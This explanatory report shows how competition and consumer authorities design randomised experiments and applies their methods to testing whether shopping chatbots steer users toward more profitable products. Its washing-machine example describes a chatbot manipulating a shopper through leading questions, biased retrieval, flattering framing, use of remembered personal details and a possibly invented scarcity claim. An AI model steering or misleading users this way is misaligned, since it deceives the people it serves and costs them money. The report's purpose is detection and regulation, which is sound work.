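# Testing whether chatbots steer consumers, using the experimental methods of competition and consumer authorities

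## Choice architecture, experiments and chatbots: the background

Competition and consumer authorities are public bodies that enforce the rules on how firms treat their rivals and customers. In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) does both jobs. These authorities have become interested in the design of websites and apps because the order of a list or a box ticked by default can change what people buy. Some run randomised experiments to measure by how much. Chatbots raise the same question. According to OpenAI's October 2026 announcement, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and over 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns on it.

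### Online choice architecture

Online choice architecture is the arrangement of options, information and prompts on a website, in an app or in a conversation. The term is neutral, since somebody has to decide which product comes first in a list, and that decision can serve the shopper or the business. Critics often speak instead of dark patterns, which are designs that benefit the business by leading users to choices they would not otherwise make. Dark patterns are only part of the subject, because a default can also protect people, as pre-installed security settings do.

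The CMA's *Online Choice Architecture* (2022), a discussion paper, sorts 21 practices into three groups. Choice structure covers how a firm lays out the options and what happens if the customer does nothing, such as when an anti-virus subscription renews unless the customer cancels it. Choice information covers what the firm tells customers and when. For example, in 2012 the CMA's predecessor pursued airlines that left a debit card fee out of the headline price and added it later. Choice pressure covers indirect influence, such as a hotel site's warning that only two rooms remain.

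The table lists all 21 practices, with the CMA's star rating of the research on each. An asterisk marks a practice that is usually or almost always harmful, according to the literature.

| Group | Four stars | Three stars | Two stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice structure | Defaults | Ranking; partitioned pricing (price components without a total); bundling; choice overload and decoys\*; sensory manipulation\*; sludge (needless friction)\*; dark nudges (ill-considered choices made easy)\* | Virtual currency in games; forced outcomes\* |
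| Choice information | Drip pricing (the full price appears late)\*; reference pricing ("was £80") | Framing; complex language\*; information overload\* | None |
| Choice pressure | None | Scarcity and popularity claims | Prompts and reminders; messengers (such as reviewers); commitment; feedback; personalisation |

The stars grade the research on a practice, not the harm it causes, as the CMA's companion *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm* (2022) explains. One star means that people have discussed an idea without testing it, two that it has some empirical support, three that controlled and reasonably large trials support it, four that other researchers have repeated the result, and five that somebody has applied it at scale. No practice received five stars. Forced outcomes, such as an item added to the basket without consent, have two stars and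 an asterisk, while defaults have four stars and no asterisk.

A chatbot that remembers its user and recommends things in a friendly voice most closely resembles two practices, personalisation and messengers. In 2022 the CMA rated the evidence for each at only two stars, a low score.

### Why a competition authority cares

Bad design can leave a shopper with the wrong product or a bigger bill, which is reason enough for a consumer authority to act. It can also weaken competition, because firms compete on what customers notice. In the CMA's example, printer makers compete hard on the price of printers but much less on the price of cartridges, which few buyers think about in the shop. Firms will put their effort into how they present fees if that earns them more than improving their products.

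Competition does not reliably fix this. A seller that shows its full price at the start looks more expensive than one that adds charges at the end, so it loses business if enough customers miss those charges.

Design can also protect a firm that is already dominant. In 2019 Google paid just under £1.2 billion to be the default search engine on phones and browsers in the UK, which some competitors told the CMA they could not match. In its 2017 Google Shopping decision, the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for displaying its own comparison service more prominently than rival services, relying partly on evidence that the top ten generic search results receive about 95% of the clicks. Prominence would probably matter even more with an assistant that names only two products, because competing products would not appear at all.

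### Randomised experiments

If shoppers who see a countdown clock buy more than shoppers who do not, the clock may be the reason, or the site may put clocks on deals that would have sold anyway. A randomised experiment separates these explanations. The researcher randomly assigns people to a control group, which gets the ordinary version or one without the feature in question, or to a treatment group, which gets the version under test. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else. A difference in behaviour too large to be explained by chance is then the effect of the design.

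The CMA's evidence review describes an experiment in which two American researchers, Luguri and Strahilevitz, offered US adults an identity-theft protection service. To refuse it, one treatment group had to get past a pre-selected "accept" button, several screens with a ten-second wait on each, and a confusingly worded last question. In that group 41.9% accepted, against 11.3% of the control group, a difference of 30.6 percentage points. The review mistakenly calls this a 371% increase. In fact 41.9 is 371% *of* 11.3, so the increase is 271%. Quoting such results in percentage points avoids this confusion.

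Few effects are that big, and small ones are hard to see. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real; researchers usually aim for 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest difference between groups that a test of a given size can reliably find. For two equal groups of n people, with a share p choosing the product in the control group, it is roughly

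2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the customary 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, for 80% power. Take p as 20%. With 500 people in each group the minimum detectable effect is about 7 percentage points, and with 2,000 it is about 3.5. Halving it always takes four times as many people. To find an effect of 2 points the researcher needs some 6,300 in each group.

Effects of 2 or 3 percentage points are common. One review that the CMA cites found that nudges in retail finance raised searching and switching by that much on average. With a 20% baseline, an experiment with 500 people in each group would miss a 2.5-point effect about five times in six. If such an experiment finds no effect, a firm cannot fairly present it as proof that the design is harmless.

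An experiment has internal validity if the design being tested caused the difference observed among participants. It lacks internal validity if, for example, impatient participants drop out of the treatment group but stay in the control group. External validity is how far the result holds for other people and settings. DellaVigna and Linos, whose comparison the CMA also reports, found that nudges had smaller effects in trials by two large American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to policy, than in trials published in academic journals. They attribute much of the gap to journals' preference for striking results, and some of it to differences between the trials, such as contact in person rather than by letter. An authority should therefore be cautious about applying an effect size from a journal to a case.

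Authorities use two kinds of experiment, and in 2023 the CMA published a paper on its use of them. In an online experiment, recruited participants make choices in a simulated shop. The researcher controls everything on the screen and needs nobody's permission, but participants know they are in a study and may care less about a pretend purchase than a real one. In a field experiment, real customers make real decisions, which greatly improves external validity. However, the researcher normally needs the firm's cooperation, which gives the firm a say in what can be tested. Firms routinely run their own field experiments, called A/B tests, to see which version of a page sells more.

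### Where a chatbot can tilt an answer

The CMA compiled its catalogue in the spring before ChatGPT appeared, and addressed AI agents in publications in 2026. Much of the catalogue also applies to chatbots, but the influence comes from a different place because a commercial chatbot is several pieces of software working together.

The core of a chatbot is a trained model, which produces the text. Its developer trained it on a vast body of writing and then adjusted it with further examples and feedback, so it may have leanings that nobody wrote down as a rule, such as a preference for a well-known brand. The operator, perhaps a retailer that rents the model, adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The model alone has no information on today's stock and prices, so a retrieval system searches a catalogue, ranks the results and adds a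 short list to the model's input. Many chatbots also keep a memory of what the user said in earlier conversations.

ChatGPT also carries paid placements. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the ad system is separate from the one that writes the answers. Software turns the conversation into search queries, a language model selects candidate ads, and an auction determines placement and price. OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes the auction as relevance-weighted and second-price. In an ordinary second-price auction, the winner pays an amount set by the runner-up's bid; here, relevance counts as well as money. The ad then appears below the reply. OpenAI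 states that ads do not influence the answers. Separate code makes that more plausible, but it is still a claim about the chatbot's behaviour that an authority could test.

Other operators may build their chatbots differently. Suppose a shopper tells a retailer's chatbot that her washing machine has broken down, she lives in a small flat and she has about £400. The retailer stocks a plain machine at £349 that would suit her. It also stocks one at £449, which earns it more and which the manufacturer has paid it to promote.

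A chatbot can start steering a shopper with its first question. It might ask a woman buying a washing machine how much washing she does, or whether noise bothers her. If the more expensive machine is the quiet one, the question about noise leads her to state a preference that the cheaper machine cannot meet. The retailer may have written that question into the system prompt, or the model may have learned to ask it in training. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines steering through the choice of questions in a simulation without human participants.

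She answers that she would like something quiet. The retrieval system searches the catalogue, finds perhaps forty machines and passes five to the model. If the ranking takes profit margin into account, the £349 machine may not be among the five. Even an unbiased model will then not recommend it, and she cannot tell that it was left out.

Next the model writes its comparison. If the cheaper machine made the list, the model can describe it as "basic" and the other as "a solid long-term choice", and both descriptions may be true. A system prompt instruction to lead with premium products would produce such wording, and so would training on many flattering reviews of the more expensive brand. In the CMA's terms this is framing, and it is also ranking if the more expensive machine comes first.

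The chatbot draws on memory when it adds that the quiet machine will not wake the baby, whom the shopper mentioned a month ago. That remark could be the most useful in the conversation and could also lead her to spend £49 more than she budgeted. Nobody can tell from the words alone whether it was meant to help her or to sell to her. There is often no neutral way to present a choice, as the CMA concedes for web pages, and a shopping assistant that never favoured any product would be useless.

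Paid placement could put the £449 machine in a sponsored box under the answer, or first in a row of product pictures. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that separated payment for position from payment for persuasion. In one version of their chatbot, sponsored products came first in the row but kept their original, neutral descriptions. In another, the layout was the same, but the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored products.

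If the shopper says she will think about it, the chatbot may reply that the discount ends tonight. This scarcity claim may come from a real expiry date in the catalogue or from the system prompt, or the model may have made it up.

Steering means moving a user's choice toward an option because it serves someone other than the user. Whether a recommendation is steering therefore depends on the reason for it, so the part of the system that produced it matters. A shopper, or a tester in her place, who sees a recommendation for a £449 washing machine cannot tell which part produced it or whether money influenced it.

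### A page and a conversation

An experimenter testing a web page can show the treatment group a copy of the page with its countdown clock and the control group the same page without it. Everyone in a group sees the same fixed screen. Websites also vary by user, and the CMA points out that a business can show thousands of customers slightly different versions, but someone designed the parts of those versions and the firm can reproduce any of them for an investigator. A chatbot generates its answer on the spot from the user's own words and whatever it has stored about her, usually with some chance in the choice of each word. Two shoppers with the same broken washing machine will read different advice, and so may one shopper who asks twice. The treatment is therefore a range of possible conversations, most of which no one has read in advance.

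A web page can also visibly separate advertising from content. Search engines and shops label sponsored results, although the CMA cites research in which people did not always understand or use such labels. OpenAI likewise labels the ads in ChatGPT and sets them apart from the answer. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which the company began testing in September 2026. A user who clicks an ad enters a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The separation is harder to see there because advice and advertising arrive in the same sentences. In the washing-machine conversation, a label would mark the sponsored picture, but the question about noise, the list of five and the word "basic" would still look like ordinary help.

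## How an authority plans and runs an experiment

*Experiments at the CMA* (CMA, 2023) sets out when the CMA would run an experiment and how. The CMA borrowed much of its approach from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK and had several years' experience of running experiments. The FCA's fullest paper on online experiments is *Using online experiments for behaviourally informed consumer policy* (Nieboer, 2020), written by one of its economists. It describes ten steps, from recruiting participants to presenting the findings. The two papers mostly agree. The CMA's covers more topics, including field experiments, while Nieboer's better explains how a reasonable-looking design can give a misleading answer.

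### What the experiment is for

An authority can test a remedy, which is a change it might impose on firms, or a theory of harm, which is its account of how a firm's conduct hurts customers or competition. The CMA expects most of its experiments to test remedies, such as a label meant to help people recognise a sponsored post. An experiment on whether a chatbot steers shoppers tests a theory of harm.

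What the control group sees depends on the purpose of the experiment. When an authority tests a remedy, the control group gets the current version and the treatment group gets the authority's proposal. When it tests for harm, the current version contains the suspected practice, so the authority has to build a version without it for the control group. It can simply delete a countdown clock, but with a chatbot, someone has to decide what the assistant would have told the shopper if it had no commercial instructions.

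The CMA suggests that one experiment can both diagnose a problem and test a remedy, because the control group shows how people fare under the current practice. But the control group alone can't show how much of the problem the practice causes. If 40% of that group buy unsuitable insurance, there is clearly a problem, but some of them might have bought it from any sales page. To find out, the researcher needs another group whose page lacks the practice. Nieboer describes an FCA experiment designed to make this kind of diagnosis for add-on insurance, the kind a shop offers with another purchase. The researchers separately varied when the offer appeared and whether participants could easily see alternative policies, so they could tell which part of the sales practice mattered.

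### Whether to run one

Before starting, the CMA asks whether an experiment would be valuable, feasible and proportionate.

An experiment is valuable if the case depends on how a firm's practice affects its customers, the answer is uncertain enough that even a finding of no effect would be informative, and the CMA can act on the result. Sometimes a cheaper method is enough. For example, if a retailer had switched on sponsored recommendations in Scotland a few months before England, its sales records might answer the question.

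Feasibility depends on finding enough participants, getting results that are valid for the purpose and having them in time for the decision. It often determines whether an authority runs an online or a field experiment, since a field experiment normally needs a firm's help. Even with that help, a field experiment may not work. The FCA's *When and how we use field trials* (2018) gives the example of a standard way of showing costs, which helps people compare products only if every firm uses it. A trial with two or three firms would not recreate that condition, but an online experiment could simulate the whole market. Nieboer adds that there may be too many versions to test in the field. If there are 15 candidate designs for a disclosure, an authority can use an online experiment to shortlist them before testing any on real customers.

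Whether an experiment is proportionate depends on the burden it places on the authority, the firms and consumers, and much of that burden is delay. The CMA estimates that experiments often take 6, 12 or even 18 months. By law it has 12 months to complete a market study and 18 for a market investigation, usually the deeper inquiry, so a slow experiment could use up all the time available. Some experiments are much quicker. *The prevalence and potential harm of defaults in online shopping*, a UK government study, examined 558 shopping journeys and then ran an online choice experiment, all between January and March 2024. Speed matters more than usual with chatbots, because the operator may replace the model several times in 18 months.

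### Customer lists and online panels

An authority can recruit participants for an online experiment from a firm's customer list or from an online panel, a pool of people who are paid to take surveys. A customer list generally gives a better sample because it consists of the firm's own customers. Ideally, the list covers every type of customer and the researcher picks from it at random. But the firm holds the list, and the CMA may need to use its formal information-gathering powers to obtain it.

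Panels are quick and cheap. Most are convenience panels, made up of people who signed up, for example by answering an advertisement. Researchers can set quotas so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age and region, but that does not make the panellists typical in other ways. The CMA cites evidence that they spend more time online than other consumers and look harder for good deals. Panels also tend to miss some groups, including elderly people. Some companies instead recruit at random from the whole population, which gives more accurate estimates but can be too expensive.

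The CMA warns against using convenience panels for everything. They can show that a bias exists, for example that people pick a more expensive product when it comes first. They are less suited to proving harm or estimating how much an individual firm has caused. Random assignment makes the groups comparable with each other, but it does not make them representative of the firm's customers. The results may still apply to those customers quite well. In one study the CMA cites, effects measured on a cheap online sample closely matched those in nationally representative samples. But if a firm sells mostly to people over 70, and the few panellists of that age are keen internet users, reweighting the data will not produce a reliable figure for that firm.

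An authority with a case against one company wants to know how that company's chatbot affects its own users, but panellists may respond differently from those users. Panellists who are used to looking for deals might ignore a sales pitch, which would make the measured effect too small. They might also use chatbots more than most people and trust them more, which would make it too large. Nobody can say in advance which bias will be larger.

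Nieboer recommends screening panellists so that they more closely resemble the people in the market. The FCA recruited people nearing retirement for an experiment on pension products, and people who had invested before for an experiment on fund charges. A chatbot test could likewise recruit people who already use the chatbot being tested and are about to buy a large appliance. They would still be volunteers, but they would know what they wanted from the appliance.

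The participants in a field experiment are real customers, but selection can still bias the results, because customers who agree to take part may behave differently from those who refuse. If the CMA cannot avoid asking for volunteers, and enough people accept, it would compare everyone who was invited, including those who declined. Selection also occurs among firms, since a company that volunteers its chatbot for testing probably expects it to pass.

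### One version each, or several

The CMA allows either a between-subject or a within-subject design. In a between-subject design, each participant sees one version, and the researcher compares the choices of different people. In a within-subject design, each participant sees several versions, and the researcher compares that person's choices across them.

A within-subject design usually needs fewer participants because it compares each person with themselves, which removes differences between careful and careless shoppers. It works well for tasks such as spotting the advertisements in a series of posts, where one answer has little effect on the next, but poorly for shopping with a chatbot. Someone who has discussed washing machines with one assistant takes its advice into the conversation with the second, and after using both she will probably guess that the study is about the difference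 between them. Randomising the order, as the CMA recommends, spreads these effects evenly between the versions but doesn't remove them.

The CMA follows academic convention in setting the number of participants. It aims for 80% power on the main comparison and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (the significance level). The sample-size calculation requires a guess at how many people in the control group will choose the product, so the CMA runs a pilot or tries several plausible values. It also limits the number of versions, since each extra one leaves fewer participants for the others. An authority that expects a firm to emphasize a null result may prefer 90% power, which requires about a third more participants.

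### Pretend choices and real ones

Most participants in online experiments make hypothetical choices for a flat fee. The CMA says the evidence is mixed on how well such choices match real behaviour. Nieboer cites research in which people were less sensitive to risk and parted with money more readily when it was pretend than when it was their own.

Nieboer's three main examples show the alternatives. In the experiment on fund charges, participants imagined that they were investing their own money. In the add-on insurance experiment, they had money to spend within the experiment, paid premiums from it and could lose some of it if they went uninsured. The third experiment concerned income drawdown, a type of pension product in which savings stay invested while the owner withdraws from them. Comparing the charges was so laborious that participants might otherwise have chosen at random, so the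 FCA paid a bonus for finding the cheapest product.

A bonus makes people try harder, but as Nieboer points out, the researcher may then learn only how well people pursue the goal they were given. This could ruin a test of steering, because a chatbot can steer a shopper by persuading her that she wants a quiet machine. A participant who earns £2 for finding the cheapest machine already knows what to look for, so the chatbot has little left to influence.

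Letting participants keep what they choose avoids this. The CMA is open to this approach and to lotteries in which only some participants receive the extra reward. Combining the two could make a realistic test affordable. For example, every participant could choose a washing machine on a £500 budget, and one in 200 could receive the machine they chose and whatever money was left over.

The researcher must also decide whether participants shop under invented circumstances or their own. A vignette gives everyone the same invented situation, such as a small flat and a budget of £400. Profiles let participants choose whichever of several situations is closest to their own. The third option is to use their real circumstances. Nieboer considers profiles a safe choice for testing policies. Real circumstances are the most convincing, but they require a larger sample and may leave no clearly best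 product. They are also useful for testing a chatbot, because a remark about not waking the baby will have little effect on someone who has only been asked to imagine having one.

It is hard to judge whether people chose badly when their tastes differ. Researchers can get around this by including a product that dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. In the income drawdown experiment, one product dominated all the others, and the FCA counted how many participants found it. Neither washing machine in the earlier example dominates the other, because the £449 machine is quieter. A test catalogue could add a £349 machine with all the same features as the £449 one, so that buying the more expensive machine would be a mistake whatever the shopper's tastes. Shops rarely stock such pairs, so including one makes the experiment less realistic.

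### What to leave out

Every online experiment omits parts of the real situation, and some omissions change the result. Nieboer imagines a test of a mortgage cost calculator in which the researcher has removed the lenders' names. This may make the task feel unreal, so participants care less about finding a cheap mortgage and the calculator helps them less than it would in real life. In that case, a positive result is more convincing, but a null result is only weak evidence that the calculator doesn't help. Alternatively, removing the names may make participants concentrate on cost, which would make the calculator look more useful than it is. A researcher can seldom be sure in advance which will happen.

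Another of Nieboer's examples, about salespeople, is similar to testing a chatbot. Some salespeople are more persuasive than others, and a researcher could reduce the differences by restricting them all to a few set phrases. The results would be less noisy, but the conversation would no longer resemble a sale, and a larger sample would deal with the noise without a script. Writing a chatbot's replies in advance has the same drawback. Every participant gets the same treatment, but the chatbot can no longer respond to what participants tell it, which may be how it steers them.

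### Attention checks and dropout

Some people click through an online experiment without reading it. The CMA may exclude participants who finish implausibly fast, answer at random or fail an attention check, which is an instruction to select a particular answer. Nieboer is less concerned about distraction, since real shoppers are distracted too. The CMA even suggests giving participants a memory or arithmetic task to reproduce the limited attention of everyday life.

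Excluding participants for something they did after the treatment began can bias the results, because the treatment may have caused that behaviour. Suppose a persuasive chatbot closes the sale in two minutes while a neutral one takes six. A rule that removes everyone who finished in under three minutes would remove the people whom the persuasive chatbot steered most. An attention check placed before the conversation avoids this problem. The researcher should choose any exclusion rule before seeing the data.

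Dropout can do similar damage. Nieboer recommends checking whether dropout rates differ between the groups and whether different kinds of people leave, and reporting both answers with the findings. The CMA tries to prevent the problem by giving the groups tasks of similar length and similar rewards.

Suppose 1,000 people start in each group. In the control group, 950 finish and 190 of them choose the promoted product, which is 20%. In the treatment group, 850 finish and 255 choose it, which is 30%. The difference among finishers is 10 percentage points, but the extra dropouts in the treatment group may have left because they found the chatbot pushy. In the worst case, none of the 150 who left the treatment group would have chosen the product and all 50 who left the control group would have. The shares would then be 25.5% in the treatment group and 24% in the control group, a difference of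 only 1.5 points. The true effect is probably well above that, but a company's lawyers will ask about the worst case.

### What online experiments reproduce badly

In an annex on validity, the CMA lists kinds of choice that are hard to reproduce in an online experiment. The table compares them with using a shopping chatbot.

| Choices that are hard to reproduce | Does this describe a shopping chatbot? |
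|---|---|
| Highly personalised | Yes, in nearly every conversation |
| Repeated | Yes, if people keep coming back, and more so if it has a memory |
| Made over a long period | Sometimes |
| Influenced by other people | Not literally, though a friendly adviser may have a similar effect |
| From a large set of options | The catalogue is large, but the shopper may see only a handful |
| High stakes | For a mortgage, but not for a toaster |
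| Stressful or emotional | Sometimes, as when someone in debt asks for help |

Almost all commercial chatbots involve personalisation and repeated use. When a remedy involves personalisation, the CMA suggests testing a part that is the same for everyone, such as a prominent disclosure. This is inadequate when the personalised advice is itself under suspicion. It is better to include a live chatbot in the experiment, as Salvi and colleagues did, because this restores personalisation within a single session.

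Repeated use is harder to simulate, because a half-hour session cannot reproduce several months of using a chatbot. *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, an article by the law firm Bristows, gives the example of a personal shopping agent that monitors its user's spending. Someone who has relied on such an agent for months may follow its advice without looking at the alternatives, but a participant who started using it ten minutes ago probably would not.

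Simulated choices often carry over to real life. The CMA cites a review by the economist Colin Camerer, who found more than 20 cases in which behaviour was similar in the laboratory and the field, and only two in which it differed. Nieboer doubts that this evidence is conclusive for consumer policy, because academics can pick topics that are likely to generalise, while an authority has to study whatever problem it faces.

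Both papers discuss a compromise from the economists Kessler and Vesterlund, which is to trust the direction of an effect more than its size. If one warning label works better than another online, it will probably work better in a shop too, though perhaps by a different margin. Knowing the direction is enough to choose a label, and would be enough to show that a chatbot moves people toward sponsored products, but not to calculate what its customers have lost. An authority can sometimes check the size against real data. In an FCA experiment that Nieboer describes, participants' hypothetical credit card repayments were close to the real ones in their lender's records. A retailer's sales data could serve the same purpose for a chatbot.

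### The CMA's powers since 2023

When the CMA published its paper, the government was planning to let it order firms to run trials, and the CMA promised to revisit its principles once it had that power. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act) gave it the power, but the CMA does not seem to have revised the paper, whose web page still showed no update in January 2026. In February 2026 the CMA issued new guidance on market investigations (CMA, 2026), which has its own appendix on trials but does not replace the paper or list it as related reading.

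The power that the guidance covers applies only in market investigations, and only to how firms carry out information remedies, which are requirements to tell customers something. The CMA could use it to find the best layout for a price list, but not to reconsider whether firms should show one or to find out whether a chatbot steers people. The CMA expects most trials to take about eight months from its final report, and more complex ones about 12. A separate part of the Act covers digital firms that the CMA has designated as having strategic market status. Amazon's *Digital markets competition regime guidance* (2024), a consultation response, describes a power to make these firms vary their usual conduct or perform tests, which could be much more useful for studying chatbots.

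To spare firms unnecessary work, the CMA intends to stop a trial early if the first results clearly show the impact it was aiming for. This is sensible, but repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If there is no real effect, a researcher who checks the results at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as one check is significant at the 5% level, has about a 14% chance of wrongly finding one. A stricter threshold at each check can correct for this, provided the researcher fixes the plan before the trial begins.

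### Protocol, ethics review and publication

Such plans belong in the research protocol, where the CMA records the whole design and any changes to it. The protocol helps staff run the experiment accurately and lets others check or repeat the work. Setting out the analysis in advance also guards against p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until one gives a significant result. A researcher who tests 20 subgroups at the 5% level will find one false positive on average, even if the chatbot has no effect. With a chatbot, the protocol should also cover what happens if the operator updates the model during the experiment.

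Where appropriate, the CMA pre-registers an experiment by posting a summary on a public register such as the Open Science Framework. The summary covers what it will test, how it will measure the outcome and which statistical model it will use. If confidentiality prevents this, the CMA files the final protocol internally. In an investigation, a company that reads a public plan can adjust its chatbot before the test. Filing the plan internally avoids that, but outsiders then have to trust the authority about when it wrote the plan. An authority could instead lodge the protocol with an outside body that keeps it sealed until the test is over.

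The CMA also carries out an ethics review. It considers whether many participants are vulnerable, whether the research uses sensitive data or psychological manipulation, including deception, and whether anyone plans to reuse the data. A steering test could raise all these concerns. People tell chatbots about their debts and illnesses without being asked, and other researchers would want to reuse the stored conversations.

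Deception is the most difficult issue. Participants who know that the assistant is trying to sell them the £449 machine will discount its advice, so the researcher cannot tell them. Nieboer advises against misinforming participants unless misinformation is the subject of the study, and says an attentive participant should be able to work out how her choices lead to her rewards. A researcher following this advice can withhold the purpose of the study but cannot tell participants that the assistant is impartial.

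In field experiments the CMA generally prefers participants not to know that they are taking part, although its ethics review may require their consent. Nieboer thinks that people should at least be free to find out, and to opt out or revise their choice. A firm can often make this possible by telling all the customers involved that they are in a trial. Nieboer cites research in which people who knew about a nudge still responded to it, but the same may not be true of a chatbot's sales talk. An authority could also explain the experiment to buyers afterwards and let them return the machine for a full refund.

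The CMA aims to publish its results where appropriate, whether or not they are statistically significant. If authorities published only the experiments that found harm, readers would overestimate how common harm is. After a field experiment, the CMA also discusses the findings with the firm that took part, while trying not to give it an unfair commercial advantage. This could be difficult with chatbots, because a list of the phrases that sold the most washing machines would be useful to any retailer. If the CMA relies on the experiment in a case, it may also have to give the parties the dataset and research materials.

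## What the authorities' experiments tested and found

Dutch, Danish and British public bodies have published experiments on price display, paid rankings, advertising labels, defaults and switching letters. Most tested whether people notice and understand the information on a website. Fewer recorded what people chose, and even fewer recorded what people did with their own money. The CMA summarises several of these experiments in an annex to its 2023 paper.

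### Extra costs beside the price

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), which enforces both competition and consumer rules, has tested how websites should show fees added to the advertised price. ACM's *Effective online information* reports an online experiment with 1,208 participants, which Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam ran for the authority. Each participant looked at a fictitious website selling either package holidays or mobile plans. One version of each site showed the fees directly below the price. Another hid them behind an "i" symbol, and a third hid them behind clickable words such as "excluding booking fees and surcharges".

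On the holiday site, 2% of participants clicked the symbol and 7.5% clicked the words. Afterwards, 8.6% of the people who had seen the symbol were certain that there were additional costs, compared with 24.6% of those who had been shown the costs openly. The figures for the mobile site were similar, at 6.8% and 25.2%. Showing the costs openly was clearly better, but even then only about a quarter of people were certain that there were any.

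The way the site displayed the costs made no difference to whether people said they would buy. On the holiday site, the average intention to buy was 4.44 out of 7 when the costs were hidden behind the symbol and 4.40 when they were visible. ACM concluded that openness about fees does not harm a firm's sales, but the experiment cannot support a conclusion that strong. Only about 200 people saw each version, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Each participant also saw only one seller, so nobody could switch to a rival with a lower advertised price.

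A second ACM experiment, described by the CMA, followed people further into the purchase. Its 1,012 participants booked a holiday home on a fictitious website. One group saw prices that left out compulsory charges such as tourist tax and cleaning, which were shown behind an "i" symbol and again later in the booking. The other group saw the full price from the start. People shown incomplete prices took 20% longer to book, found the homes harder to compare, trusted the site less and were less satisfied with their choice, but the two groups made similar choices. The first experiment had found no effect on trust, perhaps because its participants never reached the stage where the missing costs appear.

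ACM then worked with three holiday-home firms to evaluate the effect of showing full prices from the start on their live sites. Customers were more satisfied and asked the support desk fewer questions, but in some cases slightly fewer visitors booked. Neither online experiment had indicated this drop. ACM suggested that rivals looked cheaper because they added their charges later. If so, requiring those rivals to show full prices from the start too might eliminate the drop. All three firms decided to show full prices anyway.

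### Labels on paid rankings

On many shopping and booking platforms, sellers can pay for a higher place in the search results. The sellers in ACM's study paid roughly 15% to 40% on top of the platform's usual fee. ACM wanted to know whether customers buy less from these sellers when a label discloses the payment.

In 2019 a platform that ACM does not name began labelling sponsored results on its website but, for a time, not in its app. The ranking worked the same way on both. This gave ACM a natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher divided people into comparison groups. The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because app users may differ from website users, but it involved real customers making ordinary purchases.

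The CMA reports that the label had no statistically significant effect on how much customers bought from sponsoring sellers. Among inexperienced customers, whom ACM defined as those with no more than one purchase in its data, buying from those sellers fell by 2.6% in relative terms. If 20% of such customers had been buying from sponsoring sellers, the label would have reduced the share to about 19.5%. An online experiment would need more than 90,000 people in each group to reliably detect a change that small.

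ACM offered three possible reasons for the weak result: customers did not notice the label, did not understand it, or did not care that a seller had paid. A brighter label would help people who overlooked it and better wording would help people who misunderstood it, but no label will change the behaviour of people who don't care.

For ACM, Leiden University recreated a popular platform and asked people to make a simulated purchase. In an initial survey, only 9% remembered the "sponsored" label and 31% could explain it, yet 57% agreed that it clearly indicated payment when asked. Asking people whether a label is clear therefore overstates how many understand it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. The results below come from ACM's report.

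| Label | Remembered it | Explained it correctly | Said they took it into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored", original design | 9% | 32% | 14% |
| "Paid position", striking colour | 15% | 54% | 34% |
| "Paid position", striking colour, more visible place | 31% | 55% | 34% |
| "Paid position", striking colour, clickable "i" | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| "Paid position", grey, with an explanation at the top of the page | 14% | 50% | 31% |

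Changing the words improved understanding in every version, while colour and placement determined how many people remembered the label. The last column is harder to believe because, in the second row, 15% remembered the label but 34% said they had taken it into account. At least 19% therefore claimed to have used a label they did not remember. These people were probably giving their opinion of paid rankings once the subject came up. The last column's figures are also self-reported and do not measure which sellers people picked.

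*Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice* (Human and Jones, 2024) describes a later British experiment that did count choices. The Behavioural Insights Team, a company that applies behavioural science to policy, ran it with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The 8,009 participants first stated what they wanted from a pair of headphones and how much they would pay, then shopped on a simulated site with 432 fictitious products. Software scored every product against each person's answers to identify their best match.

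The site listed the products in different orders for different groups. A consumer-focused ranking put the closest matches first, and 19% of the people who saw it chose their best match. A commercial ranking still considered people's preferences but favoured more expensive products, and 7% of those who saw it chose their best match. With a random order, 3% did. People who saw the commercial ranking spent an average of £7.96 more than the price of their best match, compared with £3.41 more under the consumer-focused one. They showed little sign of suspicion, since 73% of participants found the site trustworthy whichever of these rankings they saw.

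One group saw the commercial ranking with a "sponsored" label on the first, second and fifth products. The label reduced the share of people choosing one of those three positions from 38% to 30%. But the average overspend barely fell, from £7.79 to £7.71, and still only 7% chose their best match. Presumably people who avoided a labelled product took another that the same algorithm had placed nearby. Labelling individual products does little for shoppers if the whole list favours expensive ones. Giving people a menu to sort the list did not help either, and only 13% of those who had it used it.

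The best match depends on what people said they wanted before they saw any products, and some changed their minds. When the researchers showed participants the best match they had passed over, 43% preferred to keep what they had chosen. Human and Jones found similar differences between rankings after removing these people. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the ranking may have affected who wanted to switch.

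Academic studies also show that labels can change behaviour. In *Advertising Disclosures*, an online experiment with search engines, Edelman and Gilchrist (2012) randomly showed some users the label "Paid Advertisements". These users clicked 25% fewer advertisements than users who saw "Sponsored links" and 27% fewer than users who saw "Ads". *Do Sellers Benefit from Sponsored Product Listings?*, a large field study on a shopping app, found that near the top of the results, customers preferred an ordinary listing to a sponsored one for the same product in the same position, but lower down they were indifferent. ACM's natural experiment therefore shows only that one label had almost no effect on one platform.

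### Recognising advertising and understanding terms

Social media influencers often mix advertising with personal content. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Consumers benefit from visually salient standardized commercial disclosures on social media* (2021) reports two online experiments on whether people can tell them apart.

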